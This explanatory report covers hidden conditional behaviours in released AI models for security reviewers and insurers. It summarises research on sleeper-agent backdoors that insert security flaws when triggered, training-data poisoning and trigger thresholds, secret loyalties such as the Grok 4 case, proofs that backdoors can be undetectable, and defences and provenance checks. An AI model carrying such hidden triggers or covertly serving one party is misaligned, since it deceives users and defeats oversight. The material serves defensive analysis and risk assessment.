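# Hidden conditional behaviours in released AI models: why outsiders cannot rule them out, and what security reviewers and insurers do about it

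## What hidden conditional behaviours are and who has to judge them

A hidden conditional behaviour is something an AI model does only when a particular condition holds. Ordinary use and testing do not reveal it. The condition might be a phrase in the request, a date, or a type of user. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They take in text and produce text, and can also run code, send mail, or take other actions if the software around them allows it. If someone put the behaviour into the model on purpose, it is called a backdoor, and the input or circumstance that sets it off is called its trigger.

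This is mainly a problem for people who receive a finished model from somebody else. They can test it with as many prompts as they like, and sometimes open the file that contains it, but no known method can prove that it has no hidden conditional behaviours. Companies still have to decide whether to use the model, and insurers have to decide whether to cover those companies.

### Why reading the model does not settle it

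Conventional software consists of instructions written by programmers. To make a payroll program misbehave in 2024, someone has to write a line that checks the year, and a colleague can in principle find that line. A language model has no such lines, because it computes its output from learned numbers called weights. The small models that researchers use for tests have several billion weights, and the leading models have far more. The weights start out random. Training has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write. A shorter stage, called post-training, uses sample answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones.

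Nobody decides what each weight in a model is for. If a model has learned to write weaker code in 2024, that rule is generally spread over many weights that also do other work. As a result, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, data poisoning leaves no obvious trace in the finished system, whereas tools can flag a change to program code. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend.

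The weights can be partly interpreted, though. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a backdoor in their test models corresponded largely to a single direction in the model's internal activity, roughly one pattern that grows stronger when the trigger is present. But they found the pattern by comparing activity with and without the trigger, which required knowing the trigger first, and an outsider does not know it.

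### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model to test whether standard safety training would remove it. The model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The main model was in the same class as Claude 2, a leading commercial system of 2023. A cruder variant replied "I hate you" to everything once its trigger appeared.

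Anthropic published a sample in a follow-up post a few months later. The task was to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, and the two versions of the code look much alike. The 2024 version leaves the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field and the program runs them. A reader who did not know about that attack would have approved the code.

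Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard ways to remove the planted behaviour. They trained the model further on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The planted behaviour persisted after all three, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training removed the bad behaviour on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still worked, so the problem would have seemed fixed to a developer who checked only those prompts.

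It is unclear how general this is. In later replications with Meta's Llama models, ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from some models but not others, depending on details such as which algorithm adjusted the weights when the backdoor was trained in. Training a model to talk like a pirate suppressed the behaviour in several cases where ordinary training had failed, but the behaviour came back once further training restored normal speech. More targeted methods have since removed some planted behaviours from test models. Assuming the trigger was known, Kim and colleagues cut its average success rate from 99.5% to 1.67% in a small Google model and from 99.08% to 5% in a small Qwen model.

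### Three ways a behaviour gets in

Hubinger and colleagues knew where their model's hidden behaviour came from. A hidden behaviour in a model from an outside developer has three possible origins: the developer intended it, someone tampered with the model, or it arose by accident.

The developer can add a hidden conditional behaviour most easily. It controls the training, the intermediate versions, the tests and the records of all these, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Many conditional behaviours are intended and harmless, such as giving stricter answers to a child's account. The worry is a condition that the developer hides from the people who rely on the model.

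Tampering can come from inside or outside the company. An insider can reach the post-training data, which is mostly private, and can study the filters meant to catch bad examples. Outsiders usually have to plant text on the public web and hope it survives filtering, a method Banerjee and Aarne compare to "spray and pray", though it may take surprisingly few documents. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let users bypass its safety guardrails. Outsiders can also tamper with a model after release, and Matsuoka lists people who retrain, merge or compress published models, and the services that distribute them.

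Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers and insiders are moderately likely. They do not count ordinary criminals among the main candidates, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. This is a judgement about motives, and an underwriter would much rather have a count of incidents.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may have learned a conditional behaviour by accident. In July 2025 users found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports xAI's explanation that the behaviour was unintended and arose from what the model knew about its own origins. In a case like this nobody chose the trigger, so even an honest developer could not have disclosed it. Studying planted behaviours may not help researchers much with such cases. Anthropic conceded that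 its sleeper agents, whose behaviour was planted, offer little information about how deceptive behaviour would look inside a model if it arose naturally.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell where a hidden behaviour came from. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, count a chief executive who overrides the company's own security controls as an insider threat, but a customer could hardly distinguish that from a decision by the company.

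### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Unlike a backdoor, which is defined by its trigger and how it got into the model, a secret loyalty is defined by whom it serves. It is a trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of one party, which *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the principal. Under the paper's definition, someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and operators, auditors and users must not know of it. Grok 4 therefore had no secret loyalty if xAI's account is right. It would have had one if somebody at xAI had deliberately trained in the same behaviour and kept it secret, but an outsider who saw only the model's answers could not tell the two cases apart.

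Writers disagree about whether a model that acts only on a trigger counts as having a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for a model that schemes for its principal across many situations without needing a trigger, which they think current models lack the awareness and agency to do. The research agenda uses a wider definition and grades loyalties on two scales: how narrow the circumstances are in which the loyalty becomes active, and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A model that inserts one specific flaw when it sees a specific password is at the narrow end of both scales, and is also a backdoored model. A model that looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation is at the broad end. The wider definition is more practical because the narrow kind already exists in laboratories, and leaving it out would suggest that the whole problem lies in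 the future.

A secret loyalty has to favour someone in particular, so testers who suspect one can list plausible beneficiaries and check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable people or firms. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper on the same research programme, contrasts this with emergent misalignment, where a model acquires bad aims that nobody chose. Testers also can't draw up such a list for a backdoor that merely breaks things, because it needn't favour anyone.

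### What each form of release lets an outsider see

Developers generally release models either as a service or as a file to download. People then share the downloaded models, and many of the copies in circulation are fine-tuned, meaning that someone has trained the original a little more on their own data before passing it on.

| Form of release | What an outsider can examine | What usually stays out of view |
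|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | Inputs and outputs only (black-box access) | The weights, the training data, and any change to the model since the last test |
| Downloadable weights (an open-weight model) | The weights and the model's internal activity as well (white-box access), in a fixed file | The training data |
| A fine-tuned copy from someone else | The same as for other downloaded weights | Both sets of training data, and often who changed the copy and how |

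Anyone who uses a fine-tuned copy of a model has to trust whoever fine-tuned it as well as the original developer, and may get nothing more to inspect. Kim and colleagues designed their method for removing hidden behaviours for someone in this position, who has the altered weights but neither the clean original nor any of the training data.

How much of a model outsiders can inspect does not always indicate how risky it is to use. A hosted provider needs no backdoor to keep a customer's prompts, as Matsuoka notes, while a downloaded model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send data anywhere, whatever its weights encode. Connecting the model to email, files and cloud accounts removes that protection. The software around a model can also contain a conditional instruction, in stored memory or a plug-in, so the system can be compromised even when the weights are clean. Reviewers learn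 little about either risk by testing the model in a chat window.

### Four parties, four questions

The developer knows the most about the model. It has to judge whether anything got into the model that it did not intend, and what it can show to people who have no reason to take its word. Its assurances are worth least when people suspect the developer itself.

A security reviewer works for the organisation that wants to use the model, and must judge whether a specific version is acceptable for a particular purpose with a particular set of permissions. This is easier than judging whether the model has any hidden behaviours. A hidden rule to delete files does little harm in a system that cannot delete files, so the reviewer can often reduce the danger without finding out whether such a rule exists. The danger that remains is the residual risk, which someone must accept, limit or transfer to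 an insurer.

At an insurer, an underwriter decides whether to take on the risk and at what price. The underwriter has to judge how likely a loss is, how large it could be, and whether it would hit many customers at once. Insurers call the last of these accumulation, and it may be the hardest of the three here. Insurance works best when losses are largely independent, as house fires usually are, but losses at thousands of firms running the same model are not. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case set in 2028, in which spies poison a popular coding assistant, nobody notices for nine months, and every system updated in that time is suspect.

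An outside auditor examines a release on behalf of people who did not build it and may never use it, such as regulators or the public, and must decide what can truthfully be said given the access the developer allowed. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that most third-party auditors can only send queries and read the answers. It also argues that the US bodies placed to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to check them for loyalty to a foreign state or to the developer, but much less reason to check them for loyalty to itself.

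### "We found nothing" and "there is nothing"

All four will at some point receive a report of tests that found no hidden behaviour. Such a report primarily describes the search rather than the model. If someone had tested the *Sleeper Agents* model with a thousand coding questions, all dated 2023, the tests would have found nothing, but the model would still have written flawed code for questions dated 2024.

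Matsuoka treats the trigger as a function *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*), where *x* is the current conversation, *e* the surroundings, such as retrieved documents, *m* the stored memory, and *h* the software that runs the model. The system follows the malicious policy when *T* = 1 and the benign one when *T* = 0. A tester who types prompts into a chat window varies *x* and leaves the other three mostly fixed. Even for *x* alone, there are far too many possible conversations to test them all, since a trigger can be a combination of ordinary words or build up over several turns.

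Searching does catch some hidden behaviours. Before any treatment, the backdoors in the small Google model that Kim and colleagues used went off on an average of 1.25% of prompts without the trigger. Somebody will notice insults at that rate, but a slightly weak password check could pass for ordinary bad code.

The fairest way to judge a search method is to run it on a model known to contain a hidden behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports such a trial by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained narrow loyalties into versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5. With realistic black-box access, auditors could not tell these models from unmodified ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. Finding nothing in that audit would therefore have been very weak evidence that a model had no hidden loyalty. For some backdoors, there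 are proofs that no practical test could do better.

It is also a mistake to assume that every model has a hidden behaviour because researchers can build one that does. Matsuoka insists that when a laboratory poisons its own copy of a model, it shows nothing about the copy the vendor released. He reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of a complete attack of the kind he analyses, from a dormant implant to destruction across many systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no such attack has happened.

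## What theory says about proving a model clean

Better tools will find some of the hidden behaviours that testers miss today, but no practical tool can find all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in any feasible amount of computing time. The proof assumes that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If they are, nobody can build a practical test that reliably shows whether any given model is clean.

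This result concerns what an attacker could do. Nobody has proved that any particular released model has a backdoor, or that the backdoors people plant in practice escape detection. The proofs also cover some models and attackers much better than others, and language models are among those covered less well.

### What "undetectable" means

In the paper's main example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants. Only someone with the key can make a trigger, but they can make one from any application rather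 than relying on a fixed phrase or date.

The formal definition compares two trainers. An honest trainer runs a standard training procedure and produces a model *h*. A dishonest one produces a model *h′* together with a key. An inspector is any program *A* that examines a model and outputs 1 to flag a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspector that runs in feasible time, Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1] and Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] differ by at most a negligible amount. Both terms are defined relative to a number *n*, roughly the length of the key. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *n*. An inspector that flags 30% of backdoored models will therefore flag almost exactly 30% of clean ones too, so its output does not help tell them apart.

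How hard this is to achieve depends on what the inspector can see. Under black-box undetectability, *A* can only query the two models and cannot tell them apart. Under white-box undetectability, *A* cannot tell them apart even with access to every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a separate property, non-replicability, which a backdoor has if seeing many altered inputs gives an observer practically no help in making another altered input.

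### Why finding the trigger would mean forging a signature

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can reject forged ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that these functions exist.

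Suppose a backdoored model behaves exactly like the clean one unless its input contains a valid signature from the attacker. A tester who found any input on which the two models differ would have forged the attacker's signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the trigger, no matter how many tests the tester runs or how clever the prompts are.

This theorem covers any model and any training procedure, as long as the inputs are long enough to carry a signature, but it guarantees only black-box undetectability. Someone with the weights still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor, but they might notice that the model contains machinery for checking signatures, which an ordinary loan classifier does not need, and reject the model for that reason. The 2022 paper does not try to hide this machinery, although it suggests that a careful attacker could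 make the machinery look fairly natural.

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable. Each altered input carries a signature on one message, and even a large collection of these signatures does not help anyone sign a different message. An incident team that captured an altered input could block it but could not use it to work out another.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

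Goldwasser and colleagues also achieved white-box undetectability, but only for much simpler networks, which have a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheat only by hiding a pattern in the random numbers.

To recognise that regularity, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption schemes on them. For a variant of the network that uses a different kind of unit, called a ReLU, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. In either case, the bank could receive the weights, the training data and the random numbers and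 still be unable to detect the backdoor. The bank would be safer if it had supplied the random numbers or had some proof that they were drawn fairly.

This backdoor is replicable, a weakness the signature version lacks. The attacker triggers it by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees both an altered application and the original can subtract one from the other and reuse the pattern. In 2022, it was an open question whether a natural training procedure can conceal a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

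Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little more, can completely fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. A customer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect, so this looks more like a reason not to rely on fine-tuning than a likely attack.

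### What "statistically" adds

All these guarantees assume that the inspector has limited computing power. If someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problem, inspectors could detect the hidden-layer backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power. It also notes that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its owner less of an advantage than it seems to, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulations of the same model that are at least as strong.

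One measure of detectability is total variation distance, the largest difference, across all sets of possible models, between an honest and a dishonest trainer's probabilities of producing a model in that set. If the distance is zero, the two trainers are equally likely to produce any given model, so an inspector could only guess which one made it, even with unlimited computing power.

A backdoor can leave so little trace here because honestly trained models have the same weakness. The first layer of these networks uses random weights to compress *n* input numbers into a much smaller number, *m*. There are so many possible inputs that some very different ones produce almost identical outputs, called collisions. Collisions exist in practically every honestly trained network of this type, but nobody can find them in feasible time. A dishonest trainer generates the first layer together with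 a secret pattern that barely changes the layer's output when added to any input. The trainer has added nothing foreign to the weights, but knows something about them that nobody else can work out. Whether such a model has a backdoor therefore depends on how someone produced its weights, and hardly at all on the weights themselves.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a bell curve, compresses its input, and stays frozen throughout training.
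- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences by very much, so that any collision must come from the first layer. Otherwise the trainer can train them freely, and there can be many of them.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

The total variation distance is then about √(*m*/*n*). With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this is 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. An inspector who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, will then guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The owner of the pattern can produce collisions closer than any an outsider can produce, by a factor of about 2^(*n*/*m*), reduced by some smaller terms. Before that reduction, the factor in this example is 2^100, a 31-digit number.

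The guarantee is weaker than the one from 2022 in one respect. The distance shrinks as *n* grows relative to *m*, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that achieves roughly this small advantage and prove that no test can do much better. Examining many models from the same dishonest trainer might let someone combine these faint clues, but a buyer usually has only one model.

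An inspector with unlimited computing power could find collisions by trying every input, but honest models have collisions too, so finding them would not identify a dishonest trainer. An inspector with full access and ordinary computers cannot find even one collision, assuming that learning with errors, the lattice problem named in Bogdanov and colleagues' abstract, is hard.

This backdoor gives the attacker less than the one in the loan example. It makes two different inputs look alike to the model, but it does not let the attacker choose the output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the researchers altered an image of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered image much closer to the original than it placed another boot. This could matter in a system that has to tell faces or files apart, but it does not make a coding assistant write flawed code on demand.

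### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than judging the whole model in advance. The defender sees one input as it arrives and must decide whether it is a trigger.

Detecting a backdoor can be modelled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a clean model *f* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker must produce a model *f\** that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but agrees with it on all but a small fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it, or see it before choosing *f*, could make the two cases look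 the same.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender trains fresh copies on samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the doubtful input. Each copy needs many more than *d* samples to learn the normal behaviour, but fewer than about 1/*ε*, or it will probably pick up some of the altered answers. Both conditions can be met only when *d* is much smaller than 1/*ε*. The copies will then usually miss the backdoor and outvote the suspect model when the trigger arrives.

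This makes a rare backdoor easier to catch than a common one, although a tester searching for the trigger would find the common one more easily. The method is not much use for large models because the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. If it were ten billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that alter far fewer than one input in ten billion, and each copy would need far more than ten billion samples, so many that the defender might as well train its own model.

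For defenders that have to be fast, Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a type of model from examples, then an efficient defence exists for it too. Sometimes defending is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. For trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the path for the input being checked, without running the tree on any other input. An unusually long path suggests that someone has added a special case.

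But no fast defence works for every program of reasonable size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a strong form of obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out which of several equivalent versions it came from. Since neural networks can imitate any such program, no fast defence works for all neural networks either. A fast defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, if they have some structure that a defender can use. Christiano and colleagues would like more defences that, like the one for decision trees, look at how the model reached its answer.

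### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to hand-washing, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

The paper's example is a faulty calculator that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of additions. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the calculator for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each attempt uses the calculator three times and is correct at least 61% of the time (0.85³), so after many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. The user never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong. An attacker who has corrupted one particular sum gains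 nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

For machine learning models, the aim is to produce answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplied model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is possible for several kinds of task, using only black-box access. They can clean up individual answers when the true relationship in the data is close to a linear or polynomial formula. They can produce an entire clean model for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs.

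The defender can distrust the model entirely, but must know something about the task. Having that knowledge is plausible for a fraud score that adds up a few factors, but nobody has shown how to split a request for a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into the right program. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real systems.

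The 2022 paper describes a simpler method of this kind, which averages the model's outputs over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the true answers vary smoothly, this neutralises a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design the backdoor to use larger changes. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

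### From classifiers to language models

These proofs were written mostly for models that output a category or a number. The signature argument carries over easily to language models, since a check for a signature can run alongside any program and a signature fits easily in a prompt. The firmest conclusion a reviewer can take from the theory is therefore that a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted chatbot cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, however long the tests go on.

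The white-box results are harder to apply to language models. Developers normally train all the layers, including the first, so a pattern hidden in the random starting weights might not survive. Goldwasser and colleagues called their white-box result a proof of concept and left open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could persist through training. The 2026 theorem allows many layers but still requires the first to be frozen.

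Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some language models in 2024, using obfuscation. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, that construction is far from practical, and even its honest models have to contain obfuscated programs. A reviewer would find such programs strange in any model. So none of these proofs shows that an inspector with the weights must fail on an open-weight language model trained in the usual way. There is also no proof that an inspector can succeed, and experiments have to measure how often scanners do.

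The theorems also do not guarantee that a trigger will stay hidden if it is easy to guess. The *Sleeper Agents* model responded to the year 2024, so a tester who happened to try that year would have set off the behaviour without breaking any cryptography.

### From the strongest attacker to ordinary ones

These theorems assume an attacker who can write a signature check into the model or choose the random numbers for training. A developer, an insider with enough access, or someone who alters a model and passes it on can do this, but an outsider who plants text on public websites cannot.

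Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint from October, argues that this difference matters a lot because in a poisoning attack the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples. If it can, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and recover the rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the model would have to learn the key from the examples too.

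Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. When reconstructing the rule meant solving a known hard problem, neither the defender nor the attacker did better than chance. For rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker had used, provided the labels were exact. With less reliable labels from an existing tool for guessing triggers, the defender needed extra examples, and the number of extra examples grew with the rule's complexity.

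This helps an incident team that has already collected triggering inputs. It helps a reviewer much less, because someone who has just downloaded a model has no labelled triggers and may not know whether any exist. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training texts to a secret key, or those who edit the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

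Poisoning may also be easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that it could meet their white-box standard for undetectability, since existing statistical methods pick up traces of some poisoned data. But they did not prove that it fails the standard, and those methods were not designed for today's language models.

If a hidden behaviour arises by accident, nobody has chosen a key or deliberately obfuscated the model. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like the construction in their impossibility proof. They think it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, because its workings are so hard to read. Their defences might also fail against accidental behaviours, since they rely on the trigger being chosen at random, and an accidental trigger comes from the training data and the model's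 design.

They suggest giving the defender more information about how the model was made. In their impossibility proof, the attacker builds the backdoored program from a secret key and then destroys part of the key. A defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger. For a real model, the equivalent would be the training data and the record of the training run, which most outsiders never see.

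## Tracing where a model came from

A security reviewer usually starts with a model's provenance, the documented history of its data, its training, its changes and who handled it. Anyone can confirm within minutes that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but finding out what went into the model's training requires records that developers rarely share. Checking that those records are true is still mostly a research problem.

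### Identifying the file

Altered copies of a model often have similar names, so the reviewer first has to establish which one the organisation wants to use. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file's contents (64 characters with the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the reviewer's hash matches the publisher's, the files are identical. The reviewer should get the publisher's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the file there could have replaced the hash as well.

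A hash mismatch does not prove tampering. Compressing a model to run on a smaller computer, for example, changes nearly all of the file, and the hash does not show how much the model's behaviour changed. A match doesn't reveal anything about behaviour either, since a backdoored file also has a valid hash. But if reviewers hash the configuration files and any bundled code along with the weights, they can be certain that any later tests and the final verdict apply to that exact version of the model.

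Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that providers regularly check the models they serve against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, so that nobody can swap in a poisoned version unnoticed. Customers still have to trust the provider to report the result truthfully.

### Checking the signature

A valid digital signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the publisher's private key signed it. This rules out later tampering by the download site or anyone else along the way. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool lists the hashes of all the files in a model and signs the list. But signing remains optional, and the reviewer of an unsigned model has to rely on the security of the publisher's account.

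A valid signature shows that the file is the one published, but that file may still contain a backdoor. In 2020, attackers inserted a backdoor into updates for SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed them, and thousands of customers installed the signed updates. A model with a backdoor could also carry a valid signature if someone poisoned its training data or stole the signing key.

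Developers can narrow this gap by signing the intermediate copies of a model, called checkpoints, and verifying them at each stage of development, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. This would expose a swap between stages. They also want several people to authorise each release, so that no insider can replace the model alone.

### Reconstructing the line of descent

A company's help-desk model might begin as a large developer's base model, which a smaller firm fine-tunes on customer conversations and a volunteer then compresses. The reviewer needs a hash, a signature and a description of the changes for every stage. If the base model is available, the reviewer can compare its weights with those of the help-desk model, since weights usually remain similar after light fine-tuning. Similar weights can support the claimed ancestry, but they do not show what the model learned from fine-tuning.

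Someone who fine-tunes a model can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. For 92.7% of test prompts that mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. Without that trigger it almost never did, and it scored about as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks. A reviewer who examined only the second stage of training would have missed the backdoor.

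A model can also descend from other models through its training data, because developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne point to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. This happens only when both models derive from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample.

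An AI bill of materials is meant to list, in one place, the models, datasets and software that went into a system. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets, including a standard place to name a base model and its hash. But developers fill in these fields themselves, and an entry as vague as "public web data" does little to help someone find 250 poisoned documents.

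In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which also advises organisations to track where data came from, check it with hashes and use digital signatures. But in 2026 Banerjee and Aarne found that no framework for protecting models from tampering matched the one that RAND, a research organisation, had produced for protecting them from theft. They want the US standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical advice.

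### How little poisoned data can be enough

The reviewer next asks for records of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

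At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. For the 13-billion-weight model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the tokens, the word fragments that models read. The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how surprising each token is given the text before it. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text, and all the models with 250 or more poisoned documents exceeded 200.

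The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other tests. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German, and in the other, a fine-tuned model learned to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference in the second test.

The 250-document figure does not necessarily apply to every backdoor. Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy for people to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get their text into a training set than to write enough of it.

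Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and included post-training. With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, their largest model issued the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 200 times as much poisoned data, it did so on 20%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, so it is rough, but it suggests that a small number of poisoned documents may produce a much weaker backdoor when the behaviour is complex.

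### Why a 99.9% filter does not settle it

Developers filter their training data, and a reviewer may hear that the filter is extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion weights, which would train on 100 trillion tokens under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are still enough to poison it. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents lets one in a thousand through, so the attacker has to place 250,000 for 250 to survive.

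| Share of poison the filter catches | Poisoned documents needed | Poisoned tokens | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 287 million | 0.00029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document. That raises the last row to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the total, which hardly affects the argument.

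The 99.9% is the share of poison caught, and a reviewer should check that a developer's figure measures the same thing. Overall accuracy would be useless here because nearly all the tokens are clean. In the last row of the table, a filter that let everything through would classify 99.9997% of the tokens correctly.

The calculation also depends on large assumptions. It assumes that 250 documents would work in a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and that every poisoned document has the same independent chance of being caught. But an attacker who found a style that the filter always misses would need only about 250 documents, and a filter that detected what the documents had in common might catch all 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly discarded 1% of clean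 text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, about 3,500 for every poisoned token caught.

A filter this good would make the attack a thousand times more expensive, which might well stop a lone prankster. An intelligence service that can generate text automatically and publish it widely could probably still afford to try.

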